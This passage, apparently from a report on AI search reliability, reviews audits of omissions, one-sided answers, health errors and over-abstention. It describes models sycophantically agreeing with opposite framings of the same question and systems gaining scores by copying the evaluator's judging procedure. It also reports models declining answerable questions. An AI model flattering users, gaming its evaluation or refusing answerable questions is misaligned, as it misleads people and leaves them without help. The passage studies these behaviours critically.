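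More often, models seem to leave things out because they fail to identify what the reader needs. Zendel and colleagues gave a weaker model the evidence that a stronger system had collected. The weaker model became better at combining information, but its score on implied requirements rose by only 0.006 on a scale of 0 to 2. The test used just 15 requests, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the Northline case. A model can have the season-ticket exclusion in its prompt and still leave it out because the traveller never mentioned season tickets.

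Some of the team's systems tried to prevent omissions with a separate planning step, in which a model was given only the request and listed up to eight things a good answer would need. One system with this step covered 89% of vital points in the first batch, compared with 79% for a simpler version. In the second batch, the two scored almost the same on the human-written lists (68.4% and 67.9%), and none of the differences among the team's four leading systems was statistically significant.

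### Who decides which points are vital

A nugget score depends heavily on who writes the list. In 2024, one question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. A model produced a list with 11 vital points from documents that people had judged relevant. Human assessors edited a version of the list without the importance labels and ended up with six vital points. The model had labeled wars to capture more slaves "vital" and alliances with European traders "okay", and the assessors did the reverse.

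Pradeep and colleagues report two sets of marks for one answer to this question. When both the list of vital points and the marking were automated, the answer fully covered four of nine points (44%). When humans edited the list and did the marking, it covered one of six (17%).

The human marks aren't obviously better than the software's. The answer described rulers transporting captives to the coast for sale to Europeans. The software counted this as covering the point "transported captives to coastal slave forts", but the assessor gave it no credit, which seems harsh.

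Across 45 entries and 21 questions, the two procedures still ranked the systems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 means identical order). When the systems were ranked on each question separately, the correlation averaged only 0.52. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) finds closer agreement with human evaluation when software only marks the answers than when it also writes the list. This suggests that deciding what an answer should include is harder to automate than checking whether the answer includes it.

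Automated lists may also encourage gaming. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) examines how much a system can gain by copying the procedure that will judge it. In one TREC competition, improving the nuggets that a system generated for itself raised its nugget recall from 0.27 to 0.33. The answers may really have improved, since planning for the necessary points is a sensible way to write an answer. Filtering citations in a similar way raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99 when it was measured automatically, but human judges in another competition gave the team's methods scores between 0.59 and 0.80.

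Even a carefully made human list may not match what readers value. On 13 of the 17 requests in the first 2026 batch, assessors preferred the answers from a system with lower overall coverage. These answers were shorter and easier to read, but Zendel and colleagues couldn't show that this was why assessors preferred them. For two requests in the second batch, the human-written lists contained no vital points.

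No list of vital points can be right for every reader, because a point that is vital to one may be useless to another, as the season-ticket exclusion is to someone with a single ticket. Lists drawn from documents also miss any important points the documents leave out. A more defensible standard would treat a point as vital if a substantial number of the people who ask the question would lose something important without it. By that standard the exclusion is vital even if most travellers don't have a season ticket, because it saves those who do from making a pointless claim and takes only four words to include ("not for season tickets").

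### Science summaries that lose their qualifications

Scientific findings usually apply to particular people under particular conditions. Suppose a paper reports that 120 adults with mild arthritis had less pain after eight weeks on a drug. The summary "The drug reduces arthritis pain" leaves out the severity, the duration and the small number of people. Someone with severe arthritis would reasonably assume the drug would help them too.

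Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested for this in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, published in 2025. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported. For example, a summary might turn a result about the study's participants into a claim about people in general, or a description of what happened into a recommendation. Most of the models did this even when asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did it in 26–73% of cases.

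In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalization. If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralized, for example, about 35% of the models' summaries would, making them 3.5 times as likely to do so, not nearly five. The newer models in the test tended to do worse than the older ones, although all ten have since been superseded.

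Dropping a qualification can make an answer wrong as well as incomplete. If a paper reports that a drug reduced pain in a small trial, the statement "The drug reduced pain in this trial" is true, but it leaves out the number of participants, which the reader may need to know. "The drug reduces pain" is a broader claim that the paper doesn't support and that may be false. A strict citation checker should flag the broader claim, but one that accepts partial support might not. Neither would flag the missing number of participants.

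### Liver tests in Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026, The Guardian published an investigation of the health answers in Google's AI Overviews. One of the searches was "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The summaries gave numerical ranges without explaining that normal values depend on age, sex, ethnicity, medication and existing conditions, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. A person with liver disease could find their result inside the range, wrongly conclude that they were healthy and skip a follow-up appointment.

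Leaving out a condition here could do much more harm than leaving one out of an answer about a train fare. Each number might be correct for some group of patients, so checking them against a medical source wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. The reader also has little reason to suspect one, because a range looks like a complete answer to a question about a range.

The investigation also found outright errors. According to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, one summary presented the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, when it screens for cervical cancer. An expert at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called another summary "completely incorrect". An ordinary fact-checker is more likely to catch errors like these than to notice what was missing from the liver ranges.

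Google removed the summaries for two of the liver searches, and Gizmodo found short excerpts from ordinary search results in their place. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, the company declined to discuss individual removals but said it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies. Slightly reworded searches could still produce a summary. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) also reports that the removals covered specific phrases, not health searches in general.

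Blocking phrases is a weak remedy, because people can ask the same question in many ways. It also removes the summary without ensuring that readers learn what it left out. An excerpt from a web page can also omit the patient's age and sex, though it at least shows its source. A more direct fix would have been to add a sentence explaining that the range depends on the patient and that a doctor should interpret the result.

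The Guardian collected examples, so its investigation can't show how common these omissions are. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that outsiders have no good way to find out, because harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. Omissions are probably even harder to count, since a patient who feels reassured has no reason to report a problem.

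Charities would also add points that a list based only on the question might miss. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026) joined Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and others in asking the UK government for safety standards for AI-generated health information. One of their aims is for people who use AI to learn about support services. Someone who asks only for a normal range may well need a helpline if their result is worrying.

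### One-sided answers

An answer to a disputed question can mislead by giving only one side's reasons, even if they are all true. Venkit and colleagues studied this in 2024 with 21 participants who had or were working towards a PhD. Each spent about 90 minutes comparing Google with one of three answer engines: Perplexity, Bing Copilot or You.com's YouChat. They first asked questions from their own fields. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "Zoos should exist" and asked about the same issues with questions worded to support or oppose their view, such as "Why should zoos not exist?"

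Nineteen of the 21 participants complained that the answers to opinionated questions lacked a range of viewpoints. One noticed that an answer conformed to the view in the question even though its cited sources discussed both positives and negatives, so the system had found the other side but left it out.

The researchers then put 168 debate questions and 135 expert questions from these sessions to the three engines. A language model labelled each statement in the debate answers as for, against or neutral towards the position implied by the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. Between 50% and 80% of the debate answers were one-sided, depending on the engine. Perplexity did worst although it wrote the longest answers, so lack of space doesn't explain the result.

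This definition is lenient, since an answer with nineteen statements for zoos and one against would pass. It is also strict, because a one-sided answer fails even when the user wanted one side. A student preparing for a debate, for example, might ask "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" and want only the reasons it can't. The percentages therefore include some answers that gave people what they asked for. They are also from August 2024, and the products have changed since then.

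*DeepTRACE*, the 2025 follow-up by Venkit and colleagues, put the same 303 questions to newer systems, including research agents. An answer counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and also used the most confident language on a five-point scale. These are the results as of August 2025:

| System | One-sided answers to debate questions | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
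| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Debate answers were often one-sided even when the system searched more or used cautious language. GPT-5's research agent averaged 142 statements per answer, yet more than half of its debate answers left out one of the two sides entirely. Almost all of Copilot's debate answers were one-sided, though none used the most confident wording. Changing "Zoos cause animals stress" to "Zoos may cause animals stress" makes the claim more careful but doesn't add the case for zoos.

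The automatic labels may not be fully reliable. The same evaluation rated only 13% of Copilot's statements and 12% of Gemini's as relevant to the question, which is surprisingly low for commercial products and might partly reflect labelling errors. Venkit and colleagues describe human checks of the model's confidence and support ratings, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.62, but their main account doesn't describe a similar check of the for-and-against labels. The finding that one-sided answers were common is more reliable than the ranking of the systems.

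People who look up a rumour may use its wording in their search, which makes a one-sided reply more harmful. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) presents research on this problem. It opens with someone who overhears on a bus that the council plans new restrictions under a scheme called "15-minute cities" and looks the term up on Google.

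### How the question selects what is left out

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe at the expense of accuracy or balance. A sycophantic answer can contain only true statements. Suppose one traveller asks, "Why is Northline's refund policy so generous?" and another asks, "Why is Northline's refund policy so mean?" The model tells the first that passengers get their whole fare back after only an hour. It tells the second that season-ticket holders get nothing and that everyone else loses the money after 28 days. Both answers are true and could cite Source A, but the first omits the two conditions that matter most for a claim, and the second omits that the refund is for the full fare.

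This selection can happen at several steps. The system may build its search queries from the user's wording and so retrieve pages that support the user's view. The model may then favour passages that fit the question, as it seems to have done for the participant whose sources covered both sides. Post-training probably contributes, because developers adjust models based partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often like to be told they are right. One of Venkit and colleagues' participants described an engine as a "people pleaser", and another objected that it would attribute to them opinions they didn't hold.

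*DeepTRACE* includes an example in which GPT-5's research agent received opposite versions of the same debate question and gave a one-sided answer agreeing with each. The researchers interpret this as sycophancy, but the agent may also have been following the request, since a "why" question asks for reasons that support its premise. A better test would ask a neutral question, such as "Should zoos exist?", after the user has mentioned their own opinion. If the answer still left out the case against that opinion, the question's wording couldn't explain the omission.

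Answering a one-sided question exactly as asked can also mislead. A reader who asks why zoos should not exist and receives six good reasons may infer, as Grice's maxim suggests, that there is no serious reply. A system can give those reasons and add a sentence on the main argument for zoos, such as their role in breeding endangered species. The extra sentence barely inconveniences a student preparing for a debate, and it prevents the false inference.

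### When equal space misleads

Giving both sides equal space is not always the right way to fix a missing viewpoint, because it suggests to readers that the two cases are roughly equally strong. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, an answer divided evenly between yes and no would misrepresent the evidence, which is overwhelmingly against a link. Yet the one-sidedness measure would penalise an answer that simply rejected the claim and reward one that included some support for it.

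The right balance depends on what people disagree about. The dispute over zoos is largely about values, such as how to weigh an animal's freedom against the survival of its species. Evidence can inform that judgment but can't settle it, so an answer that gives only one side's values makes the judgment for the reader. When experts disagree about a fact, the answer should report the disagreement and the evidence for each side. When the evidence is settled, the answer should give the conclusion. It should mention a rejected view only if the reader has asked about it or is likely to encounter it, and then explain why it is wrong.

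Many questions mix these kinds of dispute. Someone who asks about 15-minute cities may want to know whether the council plans to confine residents to their districts, which is a factual question, or whether limits on traffic are worth the inconvenience, which is a political one. An answer that treated the whole subject as a conspiracy theory would leave out legitimate objections to the policy, while one that treated it all as an open debate would make an unsupported rumour seem credible.

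The same applies to the traveller's refund. The answer "Northline's rules give 60 minutes, but others say 120" includes both documents and would count as balanced, but it suggests the figure is in doubt when it isn't. If the answer mentions the old forum post at all, it should say that the 120-minute figure is wrong.

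## How often AI search tools fail

Auditors test the public version of an AI search tool by asking it a set of questions and counting bad replies of every kind, whereas laboratory tests usually isolate one fault. Audits published in 2025 and 2026 report failure rates from about 6% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure.

### News answers judged by journalists

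The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their criteria included accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answers separated opinion from fact.

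The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The last two figures overlap, because one answer could fail in both ways. An issue was significant if it "could materially mislead the user", according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which also gives examples of what went wrong:

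- Asked what NATO does, Copilot said the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a news story from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024.
- In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope. Francis had died, and the page ChatGPT cited had the right answer.
- ChatGPT put the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe" at seven, which was the figure for the UK alone.
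- Perplexity described surrogacy as banned in the Czech Republic, where the law neither permits nor prohibits it.

A real source contained the error in the NATO answer, so the answer isn't a hallucination in the narrow sense. The 45% covers far more than invented information, including missing context, one-sidedness, weak sources and unlabelled opinion. The judges applied newsroom standards to all of it. A less strict judge might have accepted ChatGPT's description of a French politician as lacking "experience", but one evaluator objected because the source suggested a lack of "preparation".

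Each broadcaster asked all four assistants the same 30 core questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute?" These questions produced 2,640 answers (22 × 30 × 4), the great majority of the sample. This design is well suited to testing whether the same faults recur across languages, and they did. The EBU's deputy director general, Jean Philip De Tender, told DW that the failings were "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual". But 30 questions are a small sample even of the news, and many of them concerned facts that had changed in the previous few months. The journalists evaluated the answers in June and July 2025, and the companies have replaced the models since.

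In an earlier, narrower test, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search engines excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They got more than 60% of the queries wrong, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025). Few people use a search tool that way, so the result is better evidence about attribution than about the answers a typical user would get.

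### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Two audits in early 2026 examined Google's AI overviews and reached very different figures. Oumi, a company that builds models for checking other models' claims, conducted the first at the request of The New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short, obscure facts, once in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in early 2026, after Gemini 3 had replaced it.

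For each search, the software captured the overview as an image, extracted the text and collected the cited passages. Oumi used GPT-5 to assess whether the overview gave the right answer, and its own checker, HallOumi++, to assess whether the cited passages supported each sentence in the overview.

Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two runs, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. In the second run, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported, and the cited passages supported 67% of individual claims.

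Accuracy concerns only the fact that the question asked for, while support concerns every sentence in the overview. Suppose an overview tells the traveller, "You get a full refund after 60 minutes. Northline pays within 14 days," and links to a passage that contains only the first rule. Oumi would count it as correct but not fully supported. If the second sentence were false, the overview would still count as correct. So the 56% of correct answers that weren't fully supported may include some that were supported on the point the user asked about, and the 91% of overviews counted as correct may include some with false statements elsewhere.

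Google objected that SimpleQA does not represent what people search for and that its answer key contains errors. The company prefers a verified version, which its own researchers made by checking about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. That is a fair answer to the complaint about errors but not to the one about representativeness, because the verified set contains the same kind of question.

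The objection matters most for later reports by several news outlets that AI Overviews produce millions of false answers an hour. These reports seem to apply the 9% error rate to all of Google's traffic, but nobody knows the error rate on that traffic. SimpleQA's questions are harder than most, and many searches produce no overview.

Oumi's figures may understate how often the cited pages support an overview's claims. Google's citations often link to one passage within a page, and Oumi checked claims only against those passages. It acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text. If an overview linked to the paragraph with Northline's 60-minute threshold and took the 28-day deadline from further down the page, Oumi would mark the deadline as unsupported, though a reader who scrolled down would find it. Oumi also checked its judges by hand on only a small sample, including 25 accurate overviews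 for the support checker.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked claims against the full text of every cited page. They issued 55,393 popular or rising queries from Google Trends, using a server in Virginia, between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and gave each claim one of five labels.

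| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms or by inference | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other about it | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The study's headline figure, that 11.0% of claims are unsupported, combines the bottom three labels. "Omitted" means that the sources leave out something the overview says, not the other way round. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of its cited pages mentioned. This is a kind of missing attribution, and some of the claims may well be true. The study doesn't measure incomplete answers, so an overview like the ones on liver tests could have every claim labelled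 "clear".

The 11.0% is probably higher than the share of claims that readers would find unsupported. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media and video sites such as YouTube and Facebook, which overviews cite fairly often. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather queries also inflated the 11.0%. Google fills those overviews from live data, and the temperature on the cited forecast page had changed by the time the software saved the page. This is why only 48% of claims in the "Climate" category counted as supported, compared with 95% in health and 94% in politics.

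According to NPR, Google responded to the study by saying that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and on related searches the user didn't make. Xu and colleagues had already accounted for overviews that draw on several pages by checking each claim against all the cited pages. If the support for a claim is on a page that Google retrieved but didn't cite, the system may have had good evidence, but the reader can't see it.

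Two people relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had rated the claims as better supported than they were. A bigger problem was that the software that first split the overviews into claims missed about 17% of the facts in a sample, so some overviews that passed as fully supported may contain an unsupported claim that was never checked.

### The same questions every day

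Most audits record one answer to each question, so they can't show whether a tool would give the same answer the next day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It published the first results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff assessed the responses by hand on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance on questions that matter to democracy.

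Full Fact calls the chatbots' performance "mixed". They answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented an old figure or policy as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. In a few cases a chatbot's answers changed materially from one day to the next, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer at all.

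This inconsistency makes a one-off audit much less reliable on a particular question than on the overall rate of failure. If a tool is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, an auditor who asks on Monday records a success. Across thousands of questions, such chance results should roughly cancel out, so the overall rate may still be sound. The Open Data Institute found a related problem when it compared models with the British government's own web pages. It reported that all of them had "extremely high variance", with a long tail of poor answers that the average doesn't show.

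Full Fact's design has the opposite weakness, because the roughly 1,500 answers it collected from each chatbot over ten weeks of daily questions all concern the same 22 questions. The charity's earlier work shows how much the choice of questions matters. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a Full Fact trial earlier in 2026 in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Those claims were the sort that fact-checkers investigate, whereas many of the 22 questions were ordinary.

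### Why the percentages don't line up

The EBU's 45% from 2025 and the 11% that Xu and colleagues found in 2026 count different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that AI search has improved fourfold. Even within one audit, the failure rate can vary severalfold depending on how failure is defined, as the table shows. The table includes two audits of election answers. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) had seven tools tested on questions from real voters, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

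| Audit | Broad measure | Narrow measure |
|---|---|---|
| European broadcasters, news questions | 45% of answers had any significant issue | 20% had a major accuracy problem |
| AI Overviews, SimpleQA questions | 61% of overviews were not both correct and fully supported | 9% gave the wrong answer |
| AI Overviews, trending searches | 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim | 11% of claims were unsupported |
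| Forum AI, election questions | 90% of answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 36% had a factual error |
| IFPG, how and when to vote | 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% could mislead a voter |

Failure rates depend on the unit being counted. Xu and colleagues' two figures describe the same overviews, but one counts claims and the other counts whole overviews. An average overview contained about 13 claims, so a small share of bad claims is enough to affect most answers, as with the legal research tools. Citation recall and precision use two other units, statements and links.

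Counting whole answers rather than individual claims can also make two audits' results look more alike than they are. Oumi found that 39% of overviews were correct and fully supported, and Xu and colleagues found that 42% were fully supported. But 33% of claims were unsupported in Oumi's audit, compared with 11% in Xu and colleagues'. The overviews in Oumi's test probably contained fewer claims, or had their unsupported claims concentrated in fewer answers. The audits also used different questions and standards of support, so the similarity between the 39% and 42% figures is partly a coincidence.

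Auditors seldom try to draw a random sample of what people ask, and companies don't publish one. Half of the queries in Xu and colleagues' study were about sport. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, builds its monthly test from provably false claims on controversial subjects, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The Decoder reported that the ten leading chatbots repeated false information in 35% of cases in August 2025, but that figure applies to questions designed around falsehoods. Such a test can measure how a tool copes with deliberate deception, but not how often someone asking about a recipe or a train will receive a false answer.

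AI tools can also get everyday questions wrong. In 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? asked AI tools about money, law and travel. Copilot said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed. This is wrong because it leaves out the conditions, as did the reply "A full refund" to the Northline traveller. Meta's tool got the timings and amounts wrong for flight-delay compensation.

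**What counts as a failure.** Auditors differ widely in how they treat refusals. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal can reasonably be called a failure to debunk because it leaves the falsehood unchallenged, but it is different from repeating the falsehood, and the 53% figure alone doesn't show how often each happened.

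One brand name may cover a free model, a stronger paid one and several search settings. The Media and Journalism Research Center tested the free versions of eight chatbots on civic and human rights questions in 15 countries. Testing free versions is the right way to describe what most of the public receives, but it may underrate the tools that subscribers use. An average across brands can hide even larger differences. In the IFPG audit, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors, so the average of 13.9% does not describe any of the three well. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

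Rankings also differ between audits. In the Which? test a year earlier, ChatGPT had the second-lowest score, above only Meta AI.

Human experts can notice a missing viewpoint or a misleading emphasis, but they differ in strictness, and the EBU's judges came from newsrooms in 18 countries. A model applies the same written rule to 98,020 claims, but it checks only for what the rule describes. For example, the broadcasters complained about "experience" and "preparation", but a model following Xu and colleagues' rules could have labelled that claim "vague" and counted it as supported.

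Some organizations that audit AI search tools have a stake in the results. Broadcasters supply material to AI assistants and compete with them for audiences. Oumi sells a platform for building models like the one it used as a judge, and its account of the study includes an offer of free credits. NewsGuard's business is judging the reliability of information. Google also has an interest in how people see AI Overviews, and it suggested a test set that it had made itself. These interests don't make a result false, but they can most easily affect the choice of questions and the threshold for failure, so an audit deserves more trust when outsiders can inspect both. Full Fact published its questions and model answers, and Xu and colleagues released their code and data.

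Because audits differ so much, repeating the same one is the best way to measure change. Oumi used the same questions and method in both of its runs and compared the overviews that it could collect reliably both times. The rise in accuracy and the fall in support are therefore more informative than the results of either run alone. Even repeated audits can mislead once the companies know the questions. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches on which Bing's AI summaries had failed in a test of foreign propaganda, those searches stopped producing summaries. Google said it had updated some responses. Repeating the test with the same questions would show an improvement that might not extend to other questions.

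### Compared with what?

A failure rate doesn't show whether people would have been better off looking elsewhere. The EBU's journalists measured the assistants against good journalism but didn't grade search results or news bulletins by the same rules. Without that comparison, the 45% could mean that assistants are much worse than the alternatives or only that the judges set a high standard.

NPR and NewsGuard tested how AI chatbots and ordinary search engines handle foreign propaganda (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it.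 In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

NPR counted an AI answer as a debunking only if it opened with an accurate answer or a challenge to the premise, included an accurate analysis of the premise or sources somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met all three criteria about three-quarters of the time.

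To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR used a looser standard, under which an answer failed only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo place above their results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked the falsehood most of the time, but Bing's mostly did not.

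The chatbots' advantage may be larger in practice than in this test, because a search engine passed if its first page contained even one good link. A user would have to notice that link, open it and believe it over the others. But the standard was also lenient to chatbots. Meta AI treated a fabricated report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as real and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did it warn that official confirmation was missing. NPR did not count answers like this as debunkings. They did challenge the falsehood to some extent, but many readers would have stopped before reaching that part.

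Google disputed the method, arguing that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links. The first point is correct and limits what the test can show about ordinary searches. The sample is also small. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its poor result rests on at most 14 answers. Tools may do worse on rumours that nobody has investigated. The political scientist Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

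Xu and colleagues also compared AI Overviews with ordinary search using ratings of website credibility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sites that the overviews cited averaged 0.73, and all the links on the first page of results averaged about 0.62. But few people read a whole page of results, and the top link averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the sources of the matching overviews. The top three links also scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. So how the overviews' sources compare with a searcher's depends on how far down the page the searcher goes. Ratings were missing for about 40% of the cited pages and half of the links, and an overview can still misquote a credible site.

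Both comparisons examine what appears on the screen, but studies can also compare what people know afterwards. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching for themselves. A tool that makes errors can evidently still leave its users as well informed as searching would, since searchers also misread pages and choose bad ones.

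AI tools do better than human experts in some comparisons and worse in others. In the VLAIR test of legal research, lawyers working without generative AI scored lower than every AI product. Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries of scientific papers written by people were much less likely to overstate the findings than those written by AI. The difference is probably due partly to the task. The lawyers had to find material in an enormous body of law, where a machine's speed helps, while the summarisers already had the paper and needed to preserve its qualifications.

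The right baseline for someone choosing a tool is what they would otherwise do with the same time and effort, which varies with the question. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that for some conspiracy theories the only debunking was in Turkish, and a chatbot found it and explained it in English. Most English speakers would never have found that page, so even a tool that failed a quarter of the time could leave them better informed. By contrast, election offices publish voting deadlines, and an ordinary search will usually lead to the correct date. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted it instead of searching could have lost the chance to vote.

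AI Overviews need a further comparison because Google's users can't turn them off and the links remain underneath. The fair test would show people the same results page with and without the summary, and leave them free to click or stop reading. A poor summary does little damage to readers who go on to the links, but it can mislead those who would otherwise have opened a good page.

Comparing AI search tools with ordinary search can also set too low a standard for the companies that make them. When Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for checking their own links, the share of links that failed to open fell below 1%. A product that still gives readers dead links could do better, even if its answers are better than the first page of search results.

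## Why curing one fault can worsen another

Most repairs have a serious drawback, because reducing one of the four faults often increases another. If Northline's travellers are getting false answers, the developer can make the system more cautious, but then some people with easy questions will get no answer. If the developer adds the missing conditions, each answer will contain more claims that could be wrong. Some repairs have almost no drawback, such as testing links before showing them, which takes only a little time.

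### Fewer wrong answers, more unanswered questions

A system can avoid false statements by declining to answer, but how much less useful this makes it depends on which questions it declines. A useful test therefore reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. The table shows all three for pairs of models on three tests. Kalai and colleagues published the SimpleQA results. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks about entries in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software, and told them to answer only if confident. Their employer, the testing company Artificial Analysis, has since published results for newer models.

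| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| KGHaluBench | Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 59% | 3% |
| KGHaluBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
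| AA-Omniscience | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

(Some of these figures are calculated from published scores, and rounding affects the totals.)

In the first three pairs, the more cautious model gave far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. In the fourth pair, Fable 5.1 instead attempted more questions than Fable 5, and its right and wrong answers both increased by about two points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

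These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this more directly by rewarding models during training for replying "I don't know". A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

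Models can be too cautious about answering. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes abstention rules that reduced hallucination to 0–4% in three older OpenAI models, but two of the models then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The same paper includes a 100-question test on which abstaining was always correct. A system that never answered would get full marks, so testers also need to include answerable questions.

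Abstaining also doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are better. In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, NeevaAI declined 22.7% of queries and Perplexity declined almost none, yet their citation scores were nearly the same. NeevaAI's answers appeared on an ordinary search results page, so a user who got no answer still had the links. A chatbot that declines leaves the user with nothing unless it suggests where to look. *KGHaluBench* recommends this and calls it "constructive abstention". For Northline, the reply might be "I couldn't find the rules on delays, but the ticket office can tell you."

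Grading errors can make declining to answer look less harmful than it is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a strict answer key may reject a valid answer because its wording differs from the key's. If a model declines such a question, the test records one fewer error, although the user has lost a correct answer.

### The arithmetic of longer answers

A longer answer has room for more nuggets but also contains more claims that could be wrong. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. For an answer with n claims,

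chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 40% for 10 claims and 79% for 30.

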